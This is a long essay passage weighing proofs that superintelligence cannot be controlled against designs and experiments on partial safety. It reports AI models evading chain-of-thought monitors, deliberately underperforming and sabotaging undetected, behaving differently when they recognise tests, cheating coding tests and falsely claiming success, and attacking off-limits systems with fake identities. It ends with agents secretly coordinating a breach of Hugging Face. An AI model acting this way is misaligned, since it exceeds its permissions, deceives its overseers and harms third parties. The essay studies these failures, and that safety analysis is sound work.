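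Explicit control, under which an AI carries out orders literally, leads to a paradox when a person orders the AI, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way. The paradox shows that no machine can follow every order. But a soldier given the same order is no harder to command afterwards, and the person who gave it to the AI can still switch the AI off.

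Under delegated control, the AI might act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that those people would not be us, so the AI would serve someone else's wishes. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

He sets out to prove that nobody can have both with "100% certainty". He allows that people could give up some of an AI's capability to keep some control, and he writes that such a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". This is hard to reconcile with his statement that partial safety does not exist where extinction is at stake. He may intend the concession only for systems well short of superintelligence.

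Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated a law that a regulator needs a range of responses that matches the disturbances it faces. Conant and Ashby later proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model one. This is reasonable if control means steering the system through everything it might do, but stopping the system requires less. A person can cut the power to a machine without predicting its next move, as long as the machine hasn't tampered with the power supply.

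Another theorem he quotes is about copying. Even if a builder has proved that its AI is safe, somebody else can take the program, remove the safety features and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. The proof is almost trivial, but the problem is real, and better verification would not solve it. A careful builder would also have to protect its program from theft.

In *I'm an AI expert*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, Yampolskiy writes that "the burden of proof is on those who claim that the problem is solvable". He argues that computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and that nobody has published a rigorous proof that people can control advanced AI.

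It makes sense to require developers to show that advanced AI can be controlled before they build it, just as a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. But the lack of a proof is weak evidence that control is impossible. Banks, for example, rely on encryption that nobody has proved unbreakable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and that early failures are not much evidence that a problem is hard. He adds that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

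### An argument from definitions

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, does without computer science altogether. His paper is a draft on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. He argues that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible because of what the word means. His argument has ten steps, which come down to four:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
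2. If people controlled it, at least one human would be limiting what it can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
4. That human would then be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

Rudnick's whole argument depends on the claim that only an equal can limit a superintelligence. He admits that the claim is false of intelligence in general and gives a counterexample. The fungus Ophiocordyceps infects an ant, takes over its muscles and makes it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body. The fungus controls the ant despite being less intelligent. Rudnick replies that his claim covers only superintelligences, and an ant is not one.

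That answers the ant counterexample but gives little reason to believe the claim. If less intelligent things can limit more intelligent ones elsewhere, somebody has to explain why they can't here, and the definition doesn't do that. A system could greatly outperform people at cognitive tasks while running on a computer in a locked building that somebody else has the key to. It might well get out, but that would depend on locks, networks and persuasion, so the definition alone can't settle it.

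Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have suggested that people could instruct a system while it is still manageable, so that it keeps the instructions as it improves. Rudnick does not count this as genuine control. He may be right that "control" is the wrong word, but most people would be happy with the result.

### Newer results

More recent authors have tried to strengthen the case. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that checking safety is intractable even if some error is acceptable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the undecidability results to systems that rewrite themselves. *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) offers no new theorem but uses existing ones to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use.

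| Work | Main claim | Systems it covers | Does accepting a small error help? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will harm people | Programs that can simulate any other program | Yes | Peer-reviewed journal |
| Yao | Five barriers, one of which is that checking safety is coNP-complete | Systems flexible enough to fit any yes-or-no rule on a large finite set of inputs | No, according to Yao | Preprint, computer check of the proofs unfinished |
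| Gumbau Mezquita | No algorithm can certify safety infallibly, completely and in reasonable time | Systems that can compute anything computable and can rewrite themselves | The main theorems require exact answers, but he argues that approximate checks fail too | Preprint |
| Großmann | General guarantees of alignment are not available | AI systems in open-ended use | Not much, because rare failures add up | Position paper, no journal named |

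Yao's term "coNP-complete" describes questions for which a single example can prove the answer is "no". One harmful output proves a system is unsafe, but proving it safe may require checking every possible input. A system that reads just 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can answer all such questions quickly.

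This result concerns the hardest cases. Yao assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any input, and that the tolerable error shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. Both assumptions are defensible for a superintelligence. But engineers may not meet the hardest cases, and Yao acknowledges that they have successfully verified hardware and software for decades.

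Yao's other barriers are weaker. One is that safe policies have "measure zero", which means that a policy picked at random has no chance of being safe. But developers don't choose their systems at random. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 also has no chance of being exactly one half, yet anyone can write down one half. Another barrier is that an AI would need impossibly many real examples of rare disasters to learn to avoid them. Developers can simulate disasters for training, as flight simulators do with engine failure, though only the disasters they think of. Yao also argues that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store, yet elsewhere in the same paper calls safety "a highly compressible concept". Experiments can test the last barrier, that training for capability works against safety.

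Gumbau Mezquita's more careful work shows that a checker that has to deal with every highly expressive system cannot be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and fast enough to use, all at once.

He then considers self-modification. Suppose the hospital's scheduling system passes an inspection on Monday and rewrites itself that night. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether Monday's certificate will still be true on Tuesday. The hospital could inspect the new version before it runs, but he would reply that each inspection takes time and may be infeasible, and that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

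He also doesn't think a second AI could do the inspecting, since any AI able to audit a general system would have to be general too and would need its own auditor. This is true of an auditor that has to work everything out for itself, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. If a system had to supply a proof that its next version was safe, a small and simple program could check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts this method, called proof-carrying code, among the ways of gaining safety by giving something up. A system that may only make changes it can prove safe has to forgo some good changes.

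*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable. But something unpredictable can still be controllable. For example, a rider can usually stop a horse despite being unable to predict everything it will do.

Großmann reports that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, and that verification is harder still for one type of transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He also cites a proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. He notes that the verification results concern the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to check.

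He replies to people who would accept a small error rate that it may still produce many failures. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times, it will fail about a thousand times. The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on how bad the failures are. A thousand bad schedules are a nuisance, while one escaped superintelligence might kill everyone.

Großmann also objects to MIRI's call to stop development until someone solves alignment. He thinks that alignment is a continuing task, so it may never be solved, and that waiting for it could delay measures society needs now. This is a good reason to ask what "solved" would mean, but it is a weaker objection to a ban, because governments could ban superintelligence and take those measures too.

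### Building systems that people can check

The usual reply to the undecidability proofs is that nobody needs to check every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends, which is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. People could design one that doesn't, and it would have little reason to run them, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

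A checker may also reject whatever it cannot verify. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into something a computer can run, often works this way. A strict one rejects code that might multiply a name by a number, even if the faulty line would never run. This rules out that kind of mistake but also rejects a few harmless programs. A checker for AI could likewise reject every program that contains the routine HarmHumans. It would wrongly reject a version of HaltHarm that never gets to its second line, but the loss would be small. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, this checker gives up completeness and keeps the other two qualities. Real harm has no such label, so a useful checker would need much stricter rules and would reject far more programs.

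Melo, Máximo and colleagues turn this reply into a design method in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment, so they propose starting from a finite set of components already proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. Every resulting system is then aligned too, and people can build an unlimited number of these systems.

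Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also describes a simpler device, a program called the judge that examines each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects the output, the system issues an approved default instead. In the hospital, the judge could check that every name on yesterday's waiting list is either on today's list or in the record of treated patients. If a name is missing, yesterday's list stays in force. The judge would block an AI that tried to shorten the list by deleting names, and the staff wouldn't need to understand how the AI worked.

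The AI has to finish its computation, or the judge will have nothing to examine. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it has a fixed number of simple operations. An AI agent runs a network in a loop, which may go on forever. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They are clear that this only lets people check whether a system is aligned and doesn't make it aligned. The check may also take far too long, since a network that reads *L* bits has 2^*L* possible inputs.

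Some people object that every real computer has finite memory, so nothing it does is strictly undecidable. Melo and colleagues answer that exhaustively checking one computer would take a much bigger one, which someone would then have to check too. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle verify a fixed, finite system, but objects that the guarantee does not carry over if the system changes itself. This is a serious problem for systems that rewrite themselves, and a reason not to let AI systems do so.

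Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that extends verification to the outside world. Großmann describes it as combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee might be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so it doesn't require the certainty that the impossibility proofs rule out. Engineers' calculations for a bridge are similar, and depend on the accuracy of their figures for the traffic and the steel. Großmann objects that having an accurate model of an open and changing world is a strong assumption.

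Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building a different kind of AI. His "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's plan would do harm, so that people could block the plan if the chance was too high. Rice's theorem still applies to this system, because answering questions is a kind of behaviour, but a wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

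Limiting an AI to answering questions may offer less protection than it seems to. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an experiment by Yudkowsky which suggests that such an AI could still persuade people to do things, and Yampolskiy once suggested restricting its answers to "yes" and "no". Bengio hopes that a system without goals would have no reason to manipulate anyone, but whether training can produce a highly capable system without goals is an empirical question.

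### The cost, and the missing definition of harm

All these designs sacrifice something. Alfonseca and colleagues think the designs sacrifice too much, because formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, like those used in train scheduling. They argue that the problems people want superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, require a system that takes the state of the whole world as input.

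They are probably right about a single system that does everything. But an epidemic involves many smaller tasks, such as designing a vaccine or planning deliveries, and people could build a restricted system for each. The results might be slower and worse than a superintelligence's. How much worse is unknown, and the theorems don't help to estimate it. In a race, a builder could drop the restrictions to avoid even a small disadvantage.

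The other difficulty is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by assuming a perfectly clear operation called HarmHumans, and they prove that no universal checker exists even then. An engineer who designs a restricted system can avoid their theorem, but still has to write down what the system must not do.

Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty with their own judge. The rule about missing names is easy to write, but it would not stop the hospital's AI from keeping every name on the list and moving the cancer patients to the bottom. The staff could add rules about cancer and then heart disease, and they would still not have a rule that no patient comes to harm. To apply such a rule, the judge would need extensive medical knowledge and would have to predict what would happen to each patient.

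Sometimes the facts that make an action harmful don't exist yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding interaction, and then the same knowledge could help somebody make a weapon. No checker could have found the harm by examining the program or the world as it was at the time.

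People can define some dangerous actions much more precisely. A judge can enforce a rule that a system must not send data outside a certain network, must not change its own code, or must stop within a second of receiving a signal. These rules concern control more than harm, and they leave out a great deal, such as what the system persuades its users to do. But a system that followed them would be much easier to correct when it did something nobody had thought to forbid.

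### What the proofs rule out and what they leave open

The undecidability proofs show that no machine can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe. More computing power or a smarter AI will not change this. The complexity results show that even where a check is possible in principle, it may take too long in the worst case.

The theorems do not show that every builder's chance of keeping control is zero, or even low. They are all consistent with a builder having a chance of 0.99 or 0.01. To conclude from them that nobody should ever build superintelligence, Yampolskiy needs his further claim that anything short of certainty is unacceptable, which is a judgement about risk. People who accept that judgement would also have to count the risks of not building superintelligence, which are not zero either.

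The proofs do not rule out useful assurance about particular designs, if builders make them checkable from the start. An inspector may be unable to establish anything about a finished system that was not designed for inspection, however long she works. Building the system from verified parts, with a fixed limit on how long it runs and a short list of things it must never do, would give her something to check. Nobody has yet shown that a superintelligence could be built this way.

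## What experiments on current models show about partial safety

The theorems don't establish how likely a builder is to keep control, but experiments can provide some evidence. If a model lies in 30% of test conversations, researchers can change its training and measure how often it lies afterwards. If it lies less often, the change made it safer, at least in conversations like those in the test.

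Nobody can test a safety measure on a superintelligence, because none exists. People have to infer whether the measure will keep working by looking at how results change between generations of models and how well weak models supervise stronger ones.

### Training out ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence that safety training works. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the research. They were given ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (caving in to what a user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

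For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then tested the model and returned a score, which the agent shared with the other four. The agents knew which tests they had to improve on but never saw the questions. They also weren't allowed to train the model to imitate a stronger one, so any gain had to come from the method.

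The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*closed* = (*score after* − *score before*) / (*best possible score* − *score before*).

A model that is honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed over three to five tests. This mean is zero if the share on any test is zero, so a method that made a model immune to one kind of jailbreak but did nothing about another would score zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

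The agents made progress on all ten kinds. For each kind, the top method also beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents had not known about. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one test to improve on, their gains did not generalise.

The study also compared the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the study does not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven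 problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers, so at least the search is cheap.

This result is good for partial safety, but only for problems that somebody has already described and can score. Misbehaviour that nobody has noticed has no test, so the agents would have nothing to work on. The study also didn't check whether the improvements survive extended further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would usually get.

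### A newer model that misbehaves less

A safety measure that works on small models could fail on the most capable ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its own safety tests, compares Astra with its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from a second model that checks its commands | 5% | 0% |
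| Looked for a way past a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system while stuck on a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions that it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused unintended outcomes in simulated office work, without a policy on when to ask for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the tests in the top two rows after Astra had finished training, so Astra cannot have practised on them. OpenAI developed the hacking test after a security incident involving its earlier models, and it reports that it did not build training exercises for it. If so, Astra applied something it had learned elsewhere to a new situation. A safety measure has to carry over in this way to be useful in the future.

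OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents and had each model take the next turn. Its monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. But Astra looked for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, which is a lesser kind of misbehaviour.

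These are OpenAI's tests of its own product, and the company warns that an attack rate of zero in one test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Rare misbehaviour may not appear even in thousands of runs. In a research exercise by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm this would do. But a model that falsifies data once in 10,000 runs on average would still have about a one in seven chance of completing 20,000 runs without doing so.

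Safety in these tests is a matter of degree. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, estimated how often hidden instructions in a web page or file could make a model do something harmful. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Yampolskiy's statement that there is no such thing as partial safety is false of current models, but he made it about systems that could cause extinction, for which 8.5% would be far too high.

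### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, the results could make it look safer than it is.

Models increasingly write, while working on a task, that they may be in a test. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra did so 9.6% of the time and Sol 2.8%, compared with 0.76% for the mixture of models that did the original work. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had written this, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it thought it was being tested. But OpenAI couldn't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test and didn't write it down.

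Apollo found much higher rates of test awareness in tests for deception and sabotage. Astra showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort, and in 50.6% at its highest level of effort. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. For example, without the explanation of harm, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

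Knowing about safety evaluations may make models look safer than they are. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how such evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, although the texts covered only testing.

If models keep getting better at recognising tests, each new generation could do better on safety tests whether or not it is safer. This lends some support to Anthropic's earlier warning that the worst scenarios might look like good ones until late in AI development.

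### Attacks in a simulation

Awareness can also have the opposite effect. A model that thinks nothing around it is real might do things in a test that it would not do elsewhere. That possibility makes the most worrying result about Astra harder to interpret.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. AISI was testing whether Astra would attack outside software that nobody had asked it to touch. Other AI models simulated the effects of Astra's actions, so no real system was at risk.

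In OpenAI's published results, Astra misbehaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Adding a clearer rule takes almost no effort, and it cut the rate thirtyfold. But it helps only with behaviour that somebody has thought to forbid, and the two remaining cases show that even an explicit rule doesn't always work.

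In some of the attacks, Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers of open-source software, and it made legitimate contributions to win their trust so that they might later accept malicious code. In late September, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra never attacked the off-limits system and Sol did so more than half the time. In both tests, a model is stuck on a hacking problem and could cheat. One possible explanation is that completing an attack on outside software takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra has more skill. Another is that Astra learned to avoid one kind of temptation but not a closely related one. Either way, OpenAI's result alone would have been a very poor basis for predicting AISI's.

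Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the findings, but it noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly decided that parts of their environment were simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model whose attacks are harmless when it correctly identifies a simulation could still do damage when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

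### Reasoning that is harder to read

If a model's behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, researchers can monitor its reasoning. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this and flag any plans to do something the first model shouldn't.

A model's actions alone can reveal misbehavior, for instance if it deletes a company's data. But when a model does poor safety research, the work looks the same whether the model lacked the ability or was holding back, and its written reasoning may be the only way to tell.

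OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol but less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell what the model is doing and why. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, which is less likely to contain incriminating statements. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

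AISI's tests suggested that the tasks models can do without writing out any reasoning may have become about ten times longer.

Astra evaded the monitors largely because testers instructed it to, and OpenAI places more weight on its good behaviour in the other tests. OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection in a large release, with monitoring as an extra layer. But some of the evidence for alignment comes from monitoring. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. A model that wrote fewer incriminating things would get fewer flags even if it behaved just as badly, so Astra's fall from 73 flags to 34 may overstate the improvement. The hacking test avoids this problem because an attack on an off-limits system is visible in the model's actions.

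OpenAI hasn't established why Astra controls its reasoning more. It is confident that neither direct pressure during training on what the model writes nor a change in the model's architecture is the cause. Some outsiders still worry about Astra's looped design, in which the model passes its internal results through the same layers again and can do more of its work before writing anything. Fortune (2026) found AI safety experts less alarmed about Astra itself than about the possibility that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that "others might" go further even if OpenAI did not.

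Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it planning something bad can teach it to hide its plans, according to research Großmann cites. OpenAI is looking at alternatives, such as reading a model's internal activity directly, but says it is unsure whether they will be enough. If later models lose as much monitorability as Astra did, OpenAI expects that it will fairly soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

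So Astra mostly behaved better than Sol, but people were less able to check that it did. For a builder who hopes to control much more capable systems, being less able to check may matter more than the better behaviour, because the builder can't rely on that behaviour without sound evidence of it.

### Supervising a stronger system

People will have to supervise a superintelligence that is more capable than they are. Researchers can imitate this by having a weaker model oversee a stronger one that is trying to beat it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this in four games and estimated how quickly the overseer's chances of success fall as the capability gap widens.

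They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the overseer has rating *E_G* and its opponent has rating *E_H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E_H* − *E_G*)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and one who is 800 points behind wins about 1%.

Each model in the study has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It also has separate ratings for how well it oversees and how well it evades oversight in each game. Engels and colleagues worked out how skill at each game depends on general ability. Below some level of general ability, a model plays very badly. Above that level, its skill rises steadily and may eventually stop improving, as it does for players of noughts and crosses once they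 know the right moves.

The figures below are their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group, by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
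| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story about an AI company | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, the overseer loses about nine times out of ten. It wins about half the time in Debate, but a judge could do as well by tossing a coin. Engels and colleagues expect the overseer's win rates to fall further against even stronger opponents.

The details are more encouraging. In the three games other than Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from extra general ability than their opponents did. For instance, more capable judges were better at picking the right side, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code the attackers gained more, but mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Among working programs, more capable models were no better at hiding the sabotage.

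No overseer in the study faced real danger, and the opponents were ordinary chatbots instructed to play the villain. An AI that can describe an escape convincingly might be unable to carry one out. The 9.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of anyone's chance of controlling a superintelligence, which might also be far more than 400 points ahead of its overseer. The study is better evidence that an overseer's chances depend on the task, and that builders could choose tasks in which the weaker side starts with an advantage.

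### When each generation helps to align the next

Many people who think partial safety is enough want to reach superintelligence in small steps, and do not expect anyone to supervise it directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises a version of this plan. Researchers begin with an AI agent that they have confirmed is not scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its own). It helps them work out how to align a slightly more capable agent and assess whether they have succeeded. That agent helps with the next one, and people hand over more of the work each time.

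Chen and colleagues have already tested something like having one AI model align a more capable one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The task was relatively easy, because the audit covered only the ten problems in the study and the early version had already received some training related to alignment. AISI's tests of Astra also found no case of the model sabotaging AI safety research. Such sabotage would defeat a plan that relies on AI models to align more capable ones.

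Even a good method can fail if people have to rely on it many times. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is

*P* = *p*^*n*.

If each of ten independent steps holds with probability 0.99, all ten hold with probability about 0.90. At 0.95 per step, that falls to about 0.60. A 0.99 chance that all ten hold requires about 0.999 at each step.

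Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to one half. If the chance of keeping control at each step is 0.99, the half-life is about 69 steps. If it is 0.95, the half-life is between 13 and 14 steps. If a new generation arrived every six months, that would be about 34 years at 0.99 and less than seven at 0.95.

Taking more, smaller steps can help because each one is easier. Whether it helps enough depends on the overseer's starting position. The table applies the Elo formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming both sides gain equally from general ability.

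| Overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally able | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 92% |

An overseer with no advantage is more likely to lose than win at each step, so extra steps only give it more chances to lose. An overseer with an advantage does better with two steps than with one, but worse with five than with two. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so adding more would not improve the overseer's odds.

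### Errors that people share, and errors they can correct

Real steps are not independent, which can make the plan either more or less likely to work. Suppose ten steps each have a 0.95 chance of success. If they were independent, the whole plan would have a 0.60 chance of working. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.95, and if no two failures ever coincide, it is 0.50.

Correlation does more harm to the evidence behind the 0.95 estimate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each of which finds that the next agent is not scheming. If a scheming agent had a 20% chance of passing each check and the checks were independent, it would pass all ten about once in ten million attempts. If all ten checks relied on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents work, it could pass all of them 20% of the time. Researchers would read the same ten papers in both cases, and each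 paper might be correct on its own terms.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, expect AIs that do research to make this worse even if none of them is scheming. Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. An AI may also make mistakes no human would make, or rely on arguments no human can follow. And it can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

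When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In the study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheats were crude, with the agent resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low figure about agents that would.

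Those agents also had scores to aim at. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about tasks that have no score and that people are bad at judging, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model in use. They see two main ways to train agents for such tasks. Agents could practise on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, or people could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that they can check. Both approaches have unsolved problems, and nobody has a good way to combine the smaller judgements when their errors are related.

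Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment research cannot rely on finding mistakes later, as science usually does. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, and they eventually gave up the idea because of experiments. A similar mistake about an advanced AI could lead people to release it before anyone found the error.

There seems to be some room for error in the early generations of AI, because a misaligned model that is too weak to do irreparable harm gives its builder a chance to notice and try again. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of being misaligned. The chance of getting through ten generations without a failure is then about 60%. If people catch and fix four out of five misaligned models before relying on them, the failure rate per generation falls to 1%, and the chance of getting through all ten rises to about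 90%. If they can do this for the first seven generations but not the last three, the chance is about 80%. Yudkowsky and Soares have the final generations in mind when they say that there is no room for error, and no experiment on a current model reproduces those conditions.

How many failures people catch depends partly on how easy the models are to monitor. If people caught only two in five across all ten steps, the chance of success would be 0.74 instead of 0.90. A builder could therefore improve its alignment methods with every generation and still have a lower chance of success if it became worse at noticing when those methods failed.

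The time it takes to test a method also matters. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. They warn that harder problems may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Progress in capability is easier to measure, so it could pull ahead while alignment researchers wait for results. A builder that starts on the next generation before those results come in accepts a lower chance of success at that step than it could have had by waiting.

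## What incidents and company conduct show

AI companies test how well their models can hack by having them steal a piece of text, called a flag, hidden in a practice target. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went looking for the flag on other people's computers. The builder-irrelevance argument relies on the claims that no builder has reliable control of its systems and that careful builders do little better than careless ones. These incidents are evidence about both claims.

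### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

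The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a hacking test so hard that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. The most independent account of what they did instead is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts.

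They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

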